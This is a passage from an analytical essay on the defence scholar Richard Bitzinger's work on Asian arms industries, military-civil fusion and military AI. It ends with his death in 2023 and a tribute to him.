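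Israel's case also complicates Bitzinger's earlier work. According to the brief, the Israeli army deliberately avoids sweeping changes in doctrine and organization. Under Bitzinger's 2005 definition of transformation, it could therefore be one of the world's most inventive armed forces without having transformed itself.

Singapore's lack of invention does not mean that its policy failed. It can afford to buy the best foreign weapons, and it wants a domestic industry mainly to maintain and adapt them. *Critical Factors Influencing the Development of Singapore's Defense Industry*, which draws on Bitzinger's article, also lists jobs, skilled people and technology among the benefits. Singapore's experience suggests that small states can do original work, but that their governments are unlikely to pay for much of it without a pressing threat.

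### How the verdict has held up

In 2025 the journal *Defence Studies* published a special issue on small and medium powers, which Bitzinger had planned to edit. The introduction, *Defence Industry Policies of Small and Medium Powers*, largely agrees with him. Few states can make even most of their own weapons, and rising development costs, more complex technology and stronger competition are making it harder, yet many governments keep trying.

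The closing paper, *Beyond survival …* by Matthews (2025), is more hopeful. It describes a "trilemma" between autonomy, dependence and efficiency. If a country makes everything itself, it is independent, but short production runs make each weapon expensive. If it imports or shares the work, it usually pays less but gives its suppliers influence over what it can do. The government must find a mix that offers enough independence at a price it can afford. Matthews concludes from the case studies that small and medium powers can survive the limits of their size and prosper.

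That is a fairer standard than full self-reliance, which hardly any country achieves. The KF-21's American engine counts against it by Bitzinger's standard, but by Matthews's, South Korea made a reasonable bargain because it developed the radar itself and avoided the cost and risk of developing an engine. The evidence for the hopeful conclusion is limited, though, because case studies of countries that still have arms industries tend to make survival look more likely than it is.

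Bitzinger's skepticism has held up least well on exports. Poland ordered 180 South Korean K2 tanks in 2022 and another 180 in August 2025. The second contract, worth about $6.5 billion, is the kind of follow-on order he thought South Korea lacked. Japan, which relaxed its export ban in 2014, won a competition in August 2025 to supply frigates to Australia. Defense One's *Spotlight* (2025), a sponsored article, describes a slow shift across the region from importing arms toward a better balance of imports and exports.

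Bitzinger could not have foreseen Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the main reason for the Polish orders. The invasion made Poland want large numbers of tanks quickly, and South Korea could deliver them because it had kept its production lines open for its own large army. Its arms industry, which had looked like expensive insurance, had spare capacity when European factories did not. South Korea has also moved beyond the subordinate role that Bitzinger recommended in 2010, since it leads the KF-21 program and deals with American firms as a customer.

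His skepticism holds up better for the rest of the region. Southeast Asia still has no producer on South Korea's scale, and even South Korea, a rich industrial country with strong political support for the KF-21, took 25 years to get the fighter to a squadron. South Korea's success also brings back a problem he described in 1994. The country is now passing on the kind of know-how it once obtained from the United States, since Poland will build about a third of its second batch of tanks itself.

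## Commercial technology and military AI, 2016–2023

In his last years, Bitzinger wrote more about technologies that armed forces would have to get from companies with mostly civilian customers. South Korea, by contrast, had learned to make tanks and fighters largely from foreign arms makers. In 2016, a year before *Arming Asia*, he edited *Emerging Critical Technologies and Security in the Asia-Pacific*, a collection on how new technologies with military uses might affect the region's security.

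### The next revolution in military affairs

In 2005 Bitzinger doubted that Asian militaries were taking part in the revolution in military affairs (RMA), but by 2022 he expected another RMA. His commentary for the journal *Insight Turkey*, *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA* (Bitzinger 2022), took its history of the RMA from Raska, his colleague at RSIS, who counted five waves since the 1980s. Soviet theorists had the idea first. American officers studied it, then rebuilt it around information technology, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put part of it into practice in the early 2000s. The fifth wave was a growing doubt about the concept. Raska expected a sixth, led by AI, and Bitzinger agreed that it promised "a real paradigm shift".

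Many writers group AI with robotics, quantum computing and everyday devices connected to the internet as the fourth industrial revolution (4IR). The first three were based on steam and iron; steel, oil and electricity; and computers. Bitzinger expected AI to sort the huge amounts of data that modern sensors collect and to give scattered units the same up-to-date picture of a battle. It could also control armed robots, including swarms of drones directed by a single soldier.

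Bitzinger argued that armed forces should rely on commercial technology. A revolution in military affairs requires new technology as well as new doctrine and organization. Start-ups, software firms and corporate laboratories did most of the research on fourth industrial revolution technologies, and the world's commercial research and development was around ten times as large as its military equivalent. An armed force that dealt only with traditional arms makers would therefore risk losing access to the technology that might matter most.

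The tenfold figure came from a 2006 paper, and the AI boom has probably widened the gap since then. A bigger problem is that he also counted hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons, electromagnetic guns and stealth as 4IR technologies, although they come mostly from military laboratories and arms firms. His argument fits AI and computing much better than it fits these.

He also gave technology more weight than he once had. In June 2019 Raska and Bitzinger wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that "in theory" possessing AI leads to more effective weapons and so to greater military power. In 2022 Bitzinger wrote almost the same sentence about advanced technology in general, but left out "in theory". He quoted three scholars of military innovation who thought organization and doctrine at least as significant as technology, but still called technology "perhaps the most crucial determinant".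 His own work on Asia is good evidence for the scholars' view, since he had found militaries there that bought advanced weapons but neglected training and doctrine.

### Why it could take decades

Bitzinger warned readers of the commentary not to expect "game-changing" weapons that would quickly alter military balances. He thought the revolution's most dramatic effects would probably take decades. That timescale is compatible with a paradigm shift, but it makes the forecast hard to test.

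He thought the main obstacle was armed forces' limited ability to absorb new technology. Many were still in the "metal-bashing" age of the second industrial revolution and had not managed the digital one. Countries with weak military research would struggle to adapt commercial products, however easily they could buy them. The AI revolution might therefore be limited to a few large and rich countries, and highly autonomous armed drones were too complex to spread widely in the foreseeable future. But he thought small states could add simple robots, some uses of AI, and cyberattack tools to their existing forces fairly cheaply.

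The war in Ukraine has fit the exception better than the rule. Bitzinger had already noted that Ukraine was stopping Russian tanks with relatively cheap Turkish drones. Both sides then made enormous numbers of small attack drones, largely from commercial parts, and these changed how the armies fought within about three years. Human pilots steer most of them, so his forecast about highly autonomous drones may still be right. But his timescale looks too long, and Ukraine is not one of the large, rich countries he had in mind.

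Ian Bowers and Sarah Kirchberger argued in *Not so disruptive after all*, a 2021 article on navies, that 4IR technologies would bring a smaller change, improving the ways navies fight for control of the sea without overturning them. This is plausible because naval warfare has long been a contest between finding and hiding, and better sensors and software can help both sides. Under water, where radio signals hardly travel, a drone also can't rely on a constant link to its operators or to other drones.

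Bitzinger knew this work, having co-written the introduction to the collection that included the article. In his 2022 commentary he cited an earlier paper by Kirchberger on what AI and quantum computing could do for naval forces, but he did not respond to the skeptical article. Fighting in the Black Sea has since provided evidence for both views. Ukraine, with almost no navy, used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive Russian warships from the western part of the sea. It denied Russia control of those waters but did not gain full control itself, and the same methods would be harder to use far from land.

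### Military-civil fusion

Evron and Bitzinger (2023) developed the argument at book length in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Military-Civil Fusion*. Yoram Evron is a political scientist at the University of Haifa who studies China. The book grew out of two RSIS conferences in 2019 and 2020. They argued that 4IR technologies will greatly affect how well armed forces fight, and that armed forces can exploit these technologies only through a new kind of cooperation with civilians. They called this cooperation military-civil fusion (MCF) and defined it as the transfer of advanced commercial technology to military use through joint development.

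Military-civil fusion (MCF) differs from the older practice of civil-military integration (CMI) in that it involves joint development. Under CMI, the armed forces adapt products that companies have already developed for civilian customers, which specialists call "spin-on". Under MCF, the armed forces work with the company from the earliest stage of research, and the results sometimes return to the civilian market. In his commentary, Bitzinger described a common "technology well" that both sides fill and draw from. An army practices CMI when it buys finished commercial drones and adds secure radios, and MCF when it helps the manufacturer develop navigation software that both soldiers and civilians will use.

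Bitzinger's example of CMI was the 1960s microelectronics industry, which he described as civilian-based. The example is awkward because American missile and space programs were the main buyers of the first integrated circuits. In the book, Evron and Bitzinger also discuss Silicon Valley in connection with "spin-off", the movement of military technology into civilian products.

In *Military-Civil Fusion*, Kuo (2023) asked Evron what made MCF a competitive strategy. Evron replied that countries used it to gain a technological advantage over their rivals, not only to get better weapons at a lower price. This answer distinguishes MCF by its purpose, but a government could buy finished products for the same purpose. The distinction is least clear in China, the country most closely associated with the term. The book's chapter on China describes MCF there as basically a new phase of CMI.

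### The United States, China, India and Israel

Evron told Kuo that each of the four countries in the book had favorable conditions for MCF: a large defense industry, a lively high-tech sector and an intensive military modernization program. Each also had an active MCF policy, though not always a declared one.

In the United States, arms production had stayed largely separate from the civilian economy since the Second World War. The government tried to build a shared technology base in the 1990s, with programs including one for flat-panel displays, but the separation remained. Competition with China and interest in AI then led to a new attempt. The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit to speed up its use of commercial technology and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to work with technology companies, start-ups and universities. Evron and Bitzinger thought it was too soon to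 say how well this would work. The Pentagon merged the AI center into a new office in 2022, a year before the book came out.

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion (MCF) a national priority in 2015. Two years later China created a powerful commission to oversee it and issued a plan for joint work on AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and new materials. The authors judged the results mixed. Menipaz, a professor at Ben-Gurion University who reviewed the book in Hebrew, reports that they considered China ahead of the United States in AI but expected top-down management to do little for MCF in such a vast military establishment. He suggests that China may lack local, bottom-up initiatives.

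India wanted suitable weapons for its armed forces and independence from foreign suppliers, aims that can conflict, as Bitzinger had argued in *Arming Asia*. It also invested little in defense R&D and sometimes spent that money inefficiently. India had a strong civilian information-technology industry and had opened more military procurement to private companies, including through competitions for start-ups. But the authors found that the pressures for and against military-civil fusion were still in conflict.

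Israel's advantage was the close ties between its defense and high-tech sectors. Many founders and engineers know one another from military service, and a government innovation authority gives the defense ministry more formal links to start-ups. The Israeli military could not develop every new technology itself, so it increasingly relied on products made for the civilian market.

According to the book, Israel adopted 4IR technologies during a "profound doctrinal change" from large ground maneuvers to precise attacks on an enemy's most important capabilities. The technologies made this change easier but did not cause it. In 2018 Bitzinger had written that the Israeli army avoided sweeping changes in doctrine, so he had either changed his mind or accepted the judgment of Evron, who had written separately on the Israeli forces. In October 2023, four months after the book came out, Hamas attacked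 Israel, and Israel responded with a long ground war in Gaza, which showed that precise weapons had not replaced large ground operations.

The authors suggested that culture might hinder innovation in China and India, while the United States and Israel encouraged experiment and risk-taking. This is hard to reconcile with their high opinion of Chinese AI. More likely, Chinese companies innovate well but struggle to enter a defense sector that state-owned firms dominate. If so, the problem is market access, which a government can change more easily than culture.

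Bitzinger's 1994 argument about the spread of weapons technology also takes a new form under MCF. In 1994, countries acquired know-how mainly through arms contracts. Evron told Kuo that they could now import sensitive technology through civilian channels and use it in weapons, which seemed to him one of MCF's greatest benefits for China. Exporting countries had responded by tightening controls and separating their supply chains from those of rivals. But MCF could also increase trade between friendly countries, and both India and Israel allowed foreign firms to take part in such projects.

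### What reviewers said

Menipaz warmly recommended the book. He particularly liked its account of how civil-military cooperation had developed and its attention to small and medium-sized organizations. He also asked the authors to consider adding more countries to make their standards and recommendations more reliable. This criticism is fair, because the book explains success by five causes (security conditions, strategic culture, bureaucracy, market forces, and trust between civilians and soldiers), and four countries are too few to separate them. All four countries were also chosen from the likelier candidates for success.

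Balázs Taksás, a Hungarian major, recommended Bitzinger and Evron (2023) in *Defense & Security Analysis* to soldiers of every rank and to general staffs. The publisher's page for the book also carries praise from four specialists, but some of them had professional ties to Bitzinger. Raska edited a book with him, Katarzyna Zysk wrote an introduction with him, and Thomas Mahnken headed CSBA, where Bitzinger had once worked.

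### Military AI and human control

Bitzinger's other book of 2023, *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, was a collection of chapters by specialists that he edited with Raska. It examined how selected modern armies were fitting AI into their modernization plans, what strategic effects military AI might have, and which factors influenced its adoption. The chapters include both academic and policy perspectives, and their findings are the contributors' own. The editors treated adoption as something that varies and needs explaining, a more modest framing than a prediction of revolution.

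In his 2022 commentary, Bitzinger wrote that rivalry, above all between the United States and China, drives adoption, and that small states such as Israel and Singapore want technology that makes their limited forces more effective. He wrote that weak military research, lack of money and the separation of arms makers from the rest of the economy slow adoption.

Bitzinger wrote little about the dangers of military AI. His most direct treatment is a short RSIS commentary from December 2019 (Bitzinger 2019), which begins with what he called the "Skynet" trope, after the computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns against humanity. He argued that AI in drones could reduce human error and fatigue, and might one day make battlefield conduct more ethical. He called this "a technical fix, but a philosophical one as well", and acknowledged that giving a machine an algorithmic "moral compass"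 would be difficult.

The point about fatigue is reasonable, since exhausted and frightened soldiers make terrible mistakes. But a fault in shared software could appear in thousands of drones at once, whereas one soldier's error is usually limited to that soldier. The law of war also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and that judgment is hard to turn into a rule.

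Bitzinger remarked only briefly on human control in the 2022 commentary, writing that people might need to be involved in autonomous weapons only when someone had to permit the use of lethal force. He was describing a possible design and did not say whether it would be enough. The index to Evron and Bitzinger has no entry for ethics, arms control, human control or AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and it lists a single page on lethal autonomous weapons, in the chapter on India. Bitzinger does not seem to have applied to AI the careful thinking he gave to restraint in the arms trade in the 1990s and 2000s.

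### When suppliers object

Evron and Bitzinger recognized that commercial firms have different priorities from armed forces, and that some are reluctant to work with the military at all. Their book covers Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested.

In a later dispute, in 2026, the American AI company Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the government would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused these limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute supports Bitzinger's view that commercial suppliers now matter a great deal to armed forces, but it concerned the terms of use rather than a company's reluctance to take part.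 Closer cooperation from the start of research, as in military-civil fusion, could give both sides a chance to settle such terms early. It could also give the supplier more influence over how the armed forces use its technology.

### Last projects and death

Bitzinger was still working on new projects when he died in October 2023, four months after his book with Evron came out. A March 2025 post by the journal Defence Studies (2025) gave the month of his death but no exact date or cause. He was to have been a guest editor of the journal's special issue on the defense industries of small and medium powers. Ash Rossiter, Çağlar Kurç and Martin Novella edited the issue, which came out in June 2025. Kurç had also worked with him on *Defence industries in the 21st century*.

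The same issue includes Raska's (2025) eight-page *A tribute to Richard Bitzinger*, which the journal had first published that January. Its subtitle, "the future ain't what it used to be", comes from a joke usually credited to the baseball player Yogi Berra.
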